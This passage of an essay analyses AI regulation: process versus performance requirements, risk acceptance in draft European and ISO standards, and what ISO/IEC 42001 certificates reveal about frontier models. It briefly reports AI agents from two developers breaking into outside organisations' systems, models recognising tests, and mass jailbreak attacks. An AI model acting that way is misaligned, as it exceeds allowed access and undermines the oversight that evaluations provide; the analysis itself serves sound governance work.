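Performance requirements have also failed notoriously. On 1 January 1993, New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code. The code's purpose was to encourage innovation and efficiency, according to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*. It required roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could cause damage, but didn't specify how. Many builders fixed cladding directly over untreated timber frames. Water got behind the cladding and couldn't drain away, and the frames rotted out of sight. The trade magazine *Building* put the number of defective homes built between 1992 and 2002 at 89,000, a quarter of all new homes. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the financial liability.

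Earlier reviews blamed the performance-based law, a conclusion that Zuccollo and Hensen dispute. The regime that replaced the old one in 2004 was still performance-based but more conservative, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a thesis on the episode. The more convincing explanation is that the law required a result that nobody reliably verified. At the final inspection, a wall that will leak in four years can look the same as one that won't. Local authorities ran the system separately, and *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* identifies weak feedback from building outcomes to later decisions as part of the failure. Insurance and lawsuits didn't identify the main causes in time either.

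A sound house and a leaking one could both win approval under the code, so by the classification test for clauses, it didn't work as a performance requirement in practice. The AI Act's "appropriate level of accuracy" has a similar weakness until someone attaches a test to it. A provider could sell the same flawed model to hundreds of customers before anyone counted its errors. Even passing a test doesn't guarantee good performance in use. Carmakers sold diesel engines that ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road.

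### Four questions for choosing a requirement

The conditions and cases above suggest a sequence of questions a drafter can use to choose between a process requirement and a performance requirement. The drafter answers them for one failure at a time, because a product can have some failures that are easy to measure and others that are not.

1. Can anyone measure the result before harm occurs? If not, write a process requirement that covers both planning and action, and say what an assessor must be able to check. A design requirement is an alternative where the technology is stable.
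2. Is there agreement on an acceptable level? If not, require providers to measure by a set method and publish the result.
3. Are the products alike enough for one number? If not, narrow the scope to one task, or let each provider set and justify its own number.
4. Will the number outlast the revision cycle? ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, and a revision can take several more. If the number will age sooner, put it in a separate document that the committee can update quickly.

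If the answer to all four questions is yes, a pass threshold is justified. The question about measurement comes first because setting a threshold without a test would repeat New Zealand's mistake. The table applies the procedure to three products.

| | Stroke software that misses blockages | Hiring tool that scores women lower | General-purpose assistant that gives dangerous advice |
|---|---|---|---|
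| Measurable before harm? | Yes, on labelled scans | Yes, on past applications | Only for the questions testers think of |
| Agreed level? | Nearly | No | No |
| Products alike? | Yes | Partly | No |
| Number lasts? | Probably | Probably | Unlikely |
| Best fit | Pass threshold | Declaration requirement | Process requirement |

For stroke software, it is unclear whether experts could agree on a minimum level of performance. Regulators already judge individual devices without a fixed minimum, so experts could start negotiating from those decisions. A minimum also goes out of date more slowly than a target. If the best products improve from finding 95% of strokes to 99%, a minimum of 90% still keeps out a model that finds 60%. Process requirements remain useful after release, when a hospital changes its scanners or uses the model on patients unlike those in the test.

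Current standards seem furthest from the procedure's answer for the hiring tool. A tester can run the tool on past applications and find, for instance, that it shortlists 50 of every 100 men but only 40 of every 100 women. The calculation takes little work and doesn't depend on the technique the tool uses. Part of the gap might reflect real differences between the applicants, and people disagree about how large a gap to tolerate. That disagreement prevents a standard from setting a threshold, but the standard can still require the figures to be published. If the Commission set a limit, the answer could change to a pass threshold for similar kinds of job.

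Coglianese and Lazer's argument fits the general-purpose assistant best. Its users may ask about medicines, electrical repairs or anything else, and the provider may update the model several times before the standard is next revised. Testers can still measure narrower failures, such as wrong answers about doses of common drugs, and a standard could require the provider to publish those results. For other failures, the practical choice is to require the provider to search for them, act on what it finds and keep records that an assessor can challenge. However, a certificate for that work is limited evidence of how the most capable models will behave.

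## Leaving the acceptable level of risk to the organisation

A provider that must search for failures and act on what it finds still needs to know when it has done enough. No product is free of risk, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. *Risk acceptance criteria* are the rules for making that decision, and *residual risk* is the risk that remains after the provider has applied its controls. The main risk management standards call for risk acceptance criteria but let each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

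### How the process works without a set level

The steps are much the same in every standard of this type. The stroke software shows how they work, with invented numbers.

1. The provider sets its criteria. It decides that at most 1 in 100 patients with a blockage may receive treatment late because the software sent no alert.
2. It identifies hazards, or potential sources of harm. One is a missed blockage, because hospital staff may take the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient is fine.
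3. It estimates the probability and severity of each harm. In tests the model misses 10% of blockages, and staff are falsely reassured in a fifth of those cases, so 2% of patients with a blockage suffer a delay. The delay can cause permanent disability.
4. It evaluates the risk against the criteria. Since 2% is more than 1 in 100, the risk is not acceptable.
5. It controls the risk. It retrains the model, which now misses 5% of blockages, and adds a notice that a missing alert doesn't rule out a stroke. The notice halves the share of missed cases in which staff are falsely reassured, to a tenth, so 0.5% of patients suffer a delay.
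6. It judges the residual risk. The 0.5% meets the criterion. The provider then checks whether its changes created new risks, such as more false alarms, and judges all the remaining risks together.

If the provider had set its limit at 3 in 100, the original model would have passed at step 4 and the provider could have skipped the retraining. A provider that runs the tests before setting its limit can also choose one just above its own result, so an auditor should compare the date of the criteria with the date of the tests.

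### Whose risk the standards mean

ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives belong to the organisation using the guide, which should decide how much risk it is willing to take in pursuing them. Under ISO 31000, the organisation can treat a risk by sharing it through contracts or insurance. If a provider's contracts make hospitals liable for missed strokes, a model that misses 1 blockage in 5 may be a small risk to the provider, although the patients are no safer.

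ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies ISO 31000 to AI. It adds lists of AI-related objectives and sources of risk, and advises organisations to assess consequences for individuals and society as well as for the business. But it keeps ISO 31000's definition of risk. Both documents consist of guidance, so they contain no requirements for an auditor to check.

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The standard excludes business risk from its scope. It requires top management to define a policy for setting risk acceptance criteria. The policy must ensure that the criteria are based on the applicable regulations and standards and take into account the state of the art and the known concerns of stakeholders.

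ISO 14971 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk either. If a manufacturer can't practicably reduce a risk to the limit it has set for itself, it may still sell the device if it shows from data and literature that the medical benefits outweigh that risk. This makes sense in medicine, where the patient who bears the risk usually also gets the benefit. It makes less sense for a hiring tool, where the employer benefits and the rejected applicant bears the harm.

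### The draft European standard

According to a notice from the British standards body BSI, JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards, began with a proposal for a standard whose requirements would "mirror at least Article 9" of the AI Act, the article on risk management. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) listed the definition of risk among the difficulties that the Commission meant to resolve in its amended request.

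The committee finished a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described a document with methods for determining whether a provider's measures could achieve "an acceptable level of risk", and said a revised scope was awaiting approval. The public draft, prEN 18228, has a narrower scope. According to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), providers must set "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The earlier description didn't include a level either, so the revision made an existing choice explicit.

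This part of the scope is almost word for word the scope of ISO 14971, with "providers" in place of "manufacturers". The draft's clauses also follow nearly the same order, from management responsibilities through risk analysis, evaluation and control to activities after release. The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". This meets the Joint Research Centre's objection that international AI standards tend to protect the organisation's own objectives. ISO 31000 appears only in an informative annex, which contains no requirements.

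Most of what is new concerns the criteria. ISO 14971 deals with the policy for setting them in its clause on management responsibilities, while the draft has a separate section of about four pages on the criteria as well as a clause on the policy. The main provisions are these:

| Part of the draft | Subject | What an assessor can compare |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2.2 | Management's policy for establishing the criteria | The policy with the criteria the provider chose |
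| 4.4.2 | The process for establishing and updating criteria for residual risk | The criteria, and any later changes, with the reasons for them |
| 4.4.3 | The process for establishing criteria for overall residual risk | The criteria with the combined effect of all remaining risks |
| 9.3 and 10 | Evaluation of residual risk and of overall residual risk | The test results with the criteria |
| Annex C | Fundamental rights, including criteria for interferences with them | The provider's reasoning about rights with the annex's guidance |
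| Annex D | Objective evidence for the criteria | The provider's evidence with the annex's guidance |

Clause 4.4.3 matters because a product can meet the limit for each risk and still be too dangerous overall. Ten independent faults that each delay treatment for 0.5% of patients would together delay it for almost 5%. A provider that limits each fault to 1% of patients would accept all ten unless it also limited the total.

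Annex D is about a page long and, like Annex C, is informative. The draft uses the definition of objective evidence in ISO 9000, the quality management vocabulary standard: "data supporting the existence or verity of something". Data on how often a model misses a blockage, how long the delays last and how many patients recover can't establish on their own how many delays a hospital should tolerate. Evidence can show that a criterion rests on a false estimate, but two providers with the same evidence can still choose different limits.

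The guidance on fundamental rights is harder to write. ISO 14971 treats risk as a quantity that a manufacturer can reduce until it is low enough, whereas under human rights law an interference must generally have a legitimate aim and be necessary and proportionate. A provider could estimate that its hiring tool wrongly rejects 2% of disabled applicants because of their disability, but it isn't clear that any percentage would be "acceptable" in the way a rate of device faults can be. JTC 21's projects include a separate technical report on assessing the impact on fundamental rights, according to Luxembourg's standards authorities (Portail Qualité), so the committee may take this question further there.

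#### The vote and the next version

The draft went out for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* gave the end of July as the closing date. The German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), had the same text and was open for comment from 11 September to 11 November. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* gives a forecast publication date of 30 March 2027, a month after the Commission's standardisation request expires.

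If the enquiry result is positive, the accelerated procedure defers objections to the next version, which JTC 21 starts preparing straight after publication, according to CEN-CENELEC. A country that wanted a stricter clause on acceptability would then have to wait. A negative result is quite possible. EN 18286, the quality management standard, failed its enquiry because too few national members approved it, ETUC reported. National members and others submitted 1,288 comments, and the text went through revision and a formal vote before CEN-CENELEC adopted it.

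### What Article 9 adds

Schuett's *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* analyses the Act as first proposed and calls Article 9 its key provision on risk management. The final version of Article 9 describes the same cycle as the draft standard. The provider must identify, estimate and evaluate risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, adopt measures against them, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. The amendments of July 2026 left these core requirements unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

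Article 9(5) requires the measures to be such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify who judges this. In the draft standard, the provider "makes evaluations of the acceptability of the residual risks". That is a natural reading of the law, since Article 9 puts its duties on the provider, but the Act doesn't make the provider's judgement final.

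Article 9 contains two further requirements that could restrict a provider's choice of level. First, the provider must eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development. This duty is separate from the duty to reach an acceptable level, so a provider that has met its own criterion may still have to improve the system. Second, the provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The provider is therefore expected to set a number in advance for at least some properties of the system, and it again chooses that number itself.

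Medical device makers have faced a similar mismatch between a standard and the law. ISO 14971 allowed manufacturers to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which let them weigh cost. The 2012 European edition warned that EU law required reduction "as far as possible", so manufacturers who relied on the standard alone could fall short. The wording "technically feasible" could cause the same problem for prEN 18228 if a provider's criteria let it reject an affordable improvement.

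### How a provider can derive a criterion

Safety engineers have methods for choosing an acceptable level of risk. The standard EN 50126 describes three that are well established on Europe's railways, each starting from a different reference point.

French railways compare a new system with an existing one under the principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). The new system can be worse in some respects as long as its total risk is no higher. The result depends on which existing system is chosen.

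Minimum endogenous mortality, a German method, starts from the lowest death rate from technical causes in any age group, which is about 2 deaths per 10,000 people per year, among children and adolescents. The method assumes that a person is exposed to about 20 technical systems, so each system may add at most a twentieth of that rate, or 1 death per 100,000 people per year.

British law requires employers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public as intolerable, whatever the cost of reducing it, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

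The choice between these methods can decide whether a product passes. Suppose the provider of model A accepts 1 missed stroke in 20, the provider of a new model, C, accepts 1 in 5, and each model performs exactly at its limit. Each is used in a region of four million people with 1,000 blockages a year, so A misses 50 blockages and C misses 200. If staff are falsely reassured in a tenth of the missed cases, A delays treatment for 5 patients and C for 20. If a tenth of those patients die because of the delay, A causes one death every two years and C two a year.

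| Method | Reference point | A, which accepts 1 in 20 | C, which accepts 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Hospitals without the software | Passes | Passes if faster treatment for the 800 flagged patients outweighs the 20 delays |
| Comparison | A product on sale that misses 1 in 10 | Passes | Fails |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | 1 death per 100,000 people per year | Passes, at 1 in 8 million | Passes, at 1 in 2 million |
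| ALARP | The cost of a further improvement | Depends on what the next improvement costs | Fails if retraining is cheap |

Both models easily pass under the mortality method because it spreads the deaths over four million people, most of whom will never have a stroke. For a patient having a stroke, the chance of dying because of C's silence is 1 in 500. A method designed for passengers who face similar risks is therefore a poor guide for software that affects a small group of very sick people.

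ALARP works better here. If C's provider could match A, it would prevent 1.5 deaths a year in this region alone. Valuing each death prevented at £2 million gives a benefit of £3 million a year, so the provider could not refuse retraining that cost £1 million. Whether 1 in 5 is acceptable depends on whether somebody can improve on it at a reasonable cost.

### Whether both providers conform

Both providers can conform under the wording of the scope because both have objective criteria. Any tester can check whether a model misses more than 20% of blockages, so a 20% limit is as objective as a 5% limit. The word "objective" excludes a criterion such as "the risk must be reasonable in management's view", but not a lax limit.

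C's provider must also show that its product meets the limit. A note to the draft's definition of real-world testing states that verifying conformity includes verifying that the overall residual risk is acceptable. This requires more than checking paperwork, and it would exclude a model that missed 30% of blockages when the limit was 20%. But C passes if acceptability means meeting the provider's own criteria.

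An assessor might have other, better grounds for rejecting C. The limit of 1 in 5 would contradict management's policy if that policy committed the company to matching products already on sale. The evidence might also be poor, for example if the provider assumed that radiologists always catch what the software misses. C's provider could fix either problem by rewriting the policy or collecting better data, and keep its limit.

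The state of the art is the most promising ground for challenging a provider's limit. According to the draft's introduction, the provider takes it into account when determining whether a system is suitable for sale. If most stroke software misses fewer than 1 blockage in 10, C's provider needs a good explanation for a limit twice as high. However, a provider can take the state of the art into account without reaching it, and the term means accepted good practice, which is not necessarily the performance of the best products. A new field may have no accepted practice.

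C's provider might have a good reason for its laxer limit. Suppose it tuned the model to reduce false alarms, so that C wrongly flags 2% of healthy scans, compared with 10% for A. At the hospital in the earlier example, where 100 of 10,000 scans show a blockage, only about one in eleven of A's alerts is real. C sends 80 correct alerts and 198 false ones, so more than a quarter are real. If specialists there ignore a product whose alerts are rarely real, C could help more patients despite missing more strokes. An assessor who looked only at missed strokes would then reject the better product, so the judgement on overall residual risk has to cover both kinds of error.

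If C has no such advantage, the draft on its own probably doesn't exclude it. Article 9 gives a stronger reason to exclude C, since A's performance is evidence that a lower miss rate is technically feasible. Even then, C's provider could answer that A's training data are not available to it.

### Objections and replies

The obvious objection is that a regulated company that sets its own pass level has a commercial interest in a lenient one, while the people who bear the risk have no say in it. The problem gets worse if the Commission cites the finished standard, because systems that comply with it will then be presumed to meet the parts of Article 9 that it covers. An authority that wanted to stop the sale of C would have to prove that the risk is unacceptable, without being able to cite a level in the standard. The same objection applies to the safety frameworks in which frontier model developers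 set their own limits, and to the EU Code of Practice, under which developers are asked to define acceptable risk themselves.

Defenders of the approach reply that the right level depends on context. The false-alarm example supports them, because a single limit on missed strokes could have excluded the more useful product. Recital 8 of the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* similarly says that the Act's requirements apply in light of the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. But context doesn't explain why companies making the same type of product, such as stroke software, should each choose their own level. The draft leaves room for a narrower standard for such products, since its introduction notes that other standards or regulations can require specific methods for managing risk.

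Requiring providers to document their reasons is another safeguard. A provider that must explain in writing why it accepts 1 missed stroke in 5 may hesitate to accept that rate, especially if a court or journalist could later obtain the file. The safeguard depends on someone competent reading the reasons. In the US meat industry, where plants also set their own limits, most of the hazard analyses that inspectors reviewed in depth were incomplete years after the programme began.

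The state of the art can serve as a minimum requirement that rises as products improve, without any revision of the standard. According to *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, providers must apply measures that reflect the state of the art, and requirements should scale with the severity and uncertainty of the risks.

The floor is strongest where many comparable products have public results, and weakest for a new kind of product, where the first provider's own performance may be the only reference.

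Regulators can also challenge the provider's judgement. According to Mondaq, the Act's full framework for high-risk systems applies directly to medical devices, and stroke software would normally need approval from a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. The notified body could ask C's provider to justify the limit before the product went on sale. After release, national authorities can order corrective action under Article 82 against a system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even if it complies with the Act. Governments can formally object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can withdraw the standard's reference from the Official Journal.

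These powers are much weaker for a hiring tool. Its provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the company that chooses the criteria also decides whether the product meets them. An authority may not read the provider's reasons until somebody complains, and rejected applicants rarely have enough information to know they have grounds to complain.

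## What conformity with a process standard shows about a frontier model

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system. CEPA (the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank) calls the standard "AI's first global trust mark". A buyer who asks whether a *frontier model* (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time) is safe may receive this certificate as the answer. To conclude anything about the model from it, the buyer has to make several further assumptions, and for frontier models the evidence for most of them is weak.

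### What the auditors examine

ISO publishes the standard but doesn't inspect companies. Private certification bodies do the audits, and a national accreditation body checks that each certifier is competent and impartial. Sartoretto (2025), who heads Canada's first accredited certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, warns in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* about cheap certificates from firms that no accreditation body has checked. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but a buyer can easily find out whether a certifier is accredited.

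ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. The most important document for a buyer is the scope statement, which defines the activities and AI systems that the management system covers. The auditors also read the AI policy, the risk assessment method and the statement of applicability, in which the company justifies its choice of controls. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch them work and read records to check whether they do what the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, and the auditors return at least once a year.

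At the company that makes the stroke software, the auditors might ask an engineer how she assessed the risk of a missed blockage, read her assessment, and look for evidence that the retraining it called for took place. They wouldn't need to run the model on any scans.

Auditors look at only a sample of a company's work. Suppose a company has 40 AI systems, three of which have no risk assessment, and the auditors pick six systems at random. They will miss all three about 61% of the time. Auditors can improve their odds by picking the systems that look riskiest, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 acknowledges that an audit based on sampling can't guarantee full conformity.

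Certifiers of AI management systems must also follow ISO/IEC 42006. India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces many of its rules in a checklist for certifiers, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and it may not carry out their internal audits under another name. Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, but only the team as a whole needs technical knowledge of the client's activity. The team must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously affected people back to the relevant part of the management system. The certifier needs insurance or an equivalent in proportion to its clients' turnover, although according to a note this is not product liability.

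These rules make it more likely that the auditors are competent and independent, but they still audit the organisation rather than its products. ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore prohibits a company from putting the certifier's mark on a product or using it in any way that suggests the product conforms.

Before ISO/IEC 42001 was published, the Standards Council of Canada ran a pilot with two tracks. One assessed organisations against the draft standard, and the other reviewed individual AI products and services. According to Sartoretto, the council concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general" and that higher-risk uses need an additional scheme with testable criteria and sampling rules, as food safety programmes have.

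### Which developers hold certificates

Scope varies a great deal between certificates. According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard can treat a single department as an organisation, and a new company may be able to seek certification before it is fully operational. ServiceNow, a business software company, describes the scope of its certificate as "limited to" the management system supporting one product family, whose agents and tools use both its own models and other companies'.

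CEPA names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and adds that those of AWS, Google and Microsoft cover parts of their AI operations. OpenAI's public description is the broadest. According to its *Security & privacy* page, its management system covers the company's "consumer and business AI products and models", in its roles as producer and provider. The page doesn't name the certifier or give the date. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a separate table of audits by product, lists security and privacy standards as of 28 July but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

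Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025, before ISO and IEC had published ISO/IEC 42006. It named the certifier as Schellman, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. The announcement refers to "our AI management system" without naming products, but an Anthropic support article lists the standard among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API. Anthropic offers the certificate through its online trust centre. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms that the certificate exists but does not state its scope.

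Microsoft has a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* reports another for Microsoft's Azure model service, which includes models from OpenAI.

| Company | Publicly described scope | What a buyer should still ask |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models | Who issued the certificate and when? Does it cover models before release? |
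| Anthropic | Its AI management system, listed for commercial products | Does it cover consumer products and internal research? |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat; Azure AI Foundry Models; Security Copilot | Who assessed the training of models that Microsoft hosts but did not develop? |
| AWS and Google Cloud | Parts of their AI operations | Which services and models? |
| IBM | Named as a holder by CEPA | Which services and models? |

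The Microsoft row matters to anyone who uses an OpenAI model through Azure. Microsoft's certificate is evidence of how Microsoft selects, hosts and monitors the model. OpenAI made the decisions about its training data and safety tests, so evidence about those has to come from OpenAI. A buyer can check a certificate with the company that issued it. For example, Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* is searchable by company name or certificate number.

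### From "the organisation conforms" to "the model is safe"

Even with a wide scope and a clean audit, the conclusion that the model is safe depends on five further premises. The table lists each premise, what the audit contributes to it, and what evidence would support it directly.

| Missing premise | What a clean audit shows | Evidence about the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| The company identified the hazards that matter | It has a method for finding hazards and used it | The hazard list for this model, with outside reviewers' comments |
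| Its tests would detect them | It planned tests and kept the results | The test report, including the tools and number of attempts that testers gave the model |
| Its criteria are strict enough | It set criteria and applied them | The criteria, their dates and the reasons for them |
| Its controls work | It selected controls and justified the choice | Results from outsiders who tried to defeat the controls |
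| The audit covered this model | The management system covers what the scope statement names | The model versions that the auditors sampled |

A buyer who considers each of the five premises 90% likely and independent of the others should put the probability that all five are true at about 59%. The premises probably aren't independent, because a company that is careless about hazards is likely to be careless about tests too. This makes the combined probability somewhat higher, but 90% is a generous estimate for each premise when the product is a frontier model.

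In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management and collected the unsolved problems. They note that existing AI risk standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address narrow AI systems. The review identifies assumptions a buyer should not take for granted, but because it set out to find unsolved problems, it can't show how often a company's process succeeds.

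Hazard identification usually starts from a description of what a system is supposed to do. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of the design to find ways it could deviate. For the stroke software, "no alert" identifies the missed blockage. A general-purpose agent that can write code and use other programs has no comparably short description, and Ziosi and colleagues found that its complexity strains methods developed for bounded, deterministic systems. They also found that developers concentrate on a model's capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and look less systematically at the access it has and the setting it works in. Databases of past incidents are an imperfect substitute because reporting is voluntary and people are more likely to report cases that attracted attention. A company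 could follow its procedure exactly and still miss the hazard that later causes harm.

The value of a test result depends on how likely the test was to find the problem. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If the company's test detects the ability 95% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. If the test detects it only 60% of the time, the chance is still about 15%. An auditor checking that the company planned the test, ran it and filed the result could find the records in perfect order in either case.

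Tests of frontier models are likely to be of the weaker kind for several reasons. Testers may give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than its later users will have. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the result. Most tests examine one model alone, although companies increasingly let several agents interact. Some models may also recognise that they are being tested, and no feasible number of trials can rule out a very rare failure. Outside testing has limits too. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies in which testers who could see only a model's outputs found fewer risks, and others in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work and could veto publication.

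The criteria are also a weak point, because the developer sets them. In US aviation, the regulator limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight hour. No regulator has set an equivalent number for frontier developers. Many of them judge *marginal risk*, the added risk compared with a baseline such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. Suppose a company accepts any model that is at most 10% riskier than its predecessor. The risk could more than double after eight releases, and auditors would still find that every decision met the company's criteria.

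There is also little evidence that the controls work. Developers use "unlearning" methods to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but determined users can often recover it. A public competition in 2025 produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The organisers counted about 1.8 million attempts, so roughly one in 30 succeeded. That is a low rate for a single attempt, but an attacker can keep trying. Many controls are also too new to have a record in real use, so a company's statement of applicability may list a control whose reliability nobody knows.

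The premise about coverage is most likely to fail because of timing. A developer that releases a model every two months will release about six between annual audits. The management system applies to all six if they are in scope, but the auditors may not have seen records for any of them. The AIQI Consortium notes that no widely adopted standard fully covers how to keep performance consistent when a company retrains a model. Companies also often use their most advanced models internally before release, which creates another gap. Ziosi and colleagues report that little is known about how developers decide on internal use, and that some researchers suspect developers largely lack internal rules for it.

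### The older dispute about safety-critical software

Engineers argued about process evidence long before frontier models existed. Aviation authorities let manufacturers use the standard DO-178C to show that aircraft software is fit for approval. It assigns software to levels from A to E according to how bad a failure would be. Level A, for software whose failure could cause a crash, has 71 objectives, while level D has 26 and level E has none. The standard does not state that meeting a level's objectives produces a particular failure rate.

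IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sets numerical failure targets for four safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL 4 system that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, must fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers can estimate how often hardware components wear out and calculate whether the hardware meets the target. Software fails because of design mistakes, not wear, so for software the standard mainly recommends development techniques, with more rigorous ones at higher levels.

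Defenders of this approach argue that nobody can test software for long enough to demonstrate such low failure rates directly, so careful development is the best available evidence. Critics reply that little data connects particular techniques with particular failure rates. Developers can also follow a process faithfully while working from a bad specification. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software did what its designers had specified, and the specification allowed it to push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor.

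In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a committee of the US National Academies argued that following a process is not enough on its own to show that software is dependable. It wanted developers to state explicitly which properties their software must have and under what assumptions, and then to provide direct evidence, such as tests and analysis of the code, that it has them. The committee still wanted a rigorous process, partly because without one nobody can be sure that the software the engineers tested is the software the customer received.

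Neither the defenders nor the critics of DO-178C give much support to ISO/IEC 42001. The defenders are relying on more than paperwork, because DO-178C requires a good deal of product evidence. Engineers must test the software against each requirement, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If software retracts the landing gear only when the aircraft is airborne, the lever is up and the speed is below a limit, showing this takes at least four tests, and an auditor can check that all four exist. A frontier model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters instead of written decisions, so neither the requirement nor the check can be applied to it. Process evidence for a frontier model is therefore backed by less direct evidence than the process evidence that DO-178C's critics already considered insufficient.

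### Safety cases

A *safety case* is one way to supply the missing evidence. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted them.

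The developer starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For a coding agent, the main claim might be that employees can use version 3 inside the company with an acceptable risk of damage to other organisations' systems. The developer would have to argue that it has considered every route by which the agent could cause damage, that its tests would reveal such behaviour, that the acceptable level of risk is low enough and that the safeguards would stop the agent if it misbehaved. These claims supply the missing premises for one model, and a reviewer can challenge each of them. The developer also states openly that the evidence concerns version 3, whereas a certificate leaves this to its scope statement.

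Researchers began to apply safety cases to frontier models in 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic and published outlines of them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the engineering tradition of safety assurance, argue that safety cases for frontier models leave out most of what makes a safety case convincing. These cases concentrate on the decision to release a model and tend to justify it by the developer's failure to find dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices that engineers made throughout its development, and tests at the end are one step among many. A frontier safety case that followed this approach would cover choices about training data and methods, and the developer would update it until the model was withdrawn. They also criticise a published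 outline in which a claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on test evidence, without an argument connecting the two. A safety case that nobody seriously challenges becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer already wanted to do.

The critique is persuasive about development records, but it overstates its case when it suggests that frontier safety cases lose their rationale if they depart from established methods. A developer that borrows only the structure of the argument can't cite the nuclear industry's record as support, but that structure could still expose a bad inference. Frontier developers also have few proven design methods to cite, so they may have to rely on test results more than engine makers do.

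Ziosi and colleagues raise the harder problem that engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies, and a safety case can't cover a hazard its author hasn't thought of. A well-written case could give false confidence about the unpredictable failures that worry people most. Some AI safety researchers would rather developers focused on gathering evidence than on building a case for release.

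It is consistent that the 2007 committee wanted less reliance on process and that Feakins and colleagues want more attention to how developers build their models. A record of how a company filtered its training data is useful evidence when it supports a specific claim about a specific model, but if it is merely filed for an audit, it shows only that the company kept a record. A standard could require a safety case, but that would still be a process requirement unless an assessor could reject a weak case.

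### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic got into the computer systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises reports that the European Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents occurred, where the EU was affected and how they changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response.

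The incidents are a counterexample to the claim that a certified developer can't have a serious failure. Anthropic announced its certificate about 18 months before it disclosed its incidents. OpenAI's case is less clear, because its certificate has no public date and outsiders can't tell whether the company already had it in July. It is also unclear from either company's public description of scope whether the management system covered the work that led to the incidents. If it didn't, the incidents show the limits of the scope and are weak evidence about the standard.

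The incidents also can't show that ISO/IEC 42001 is useless. The studies of workplace safety certificates relied on injury counts, but nobody has comparable counts for AI agents. A developer that monitors its agents badly may have had incidents it doesn't know about, so a ranking by disclosed incidents would then penalize developers that monitor more closely.

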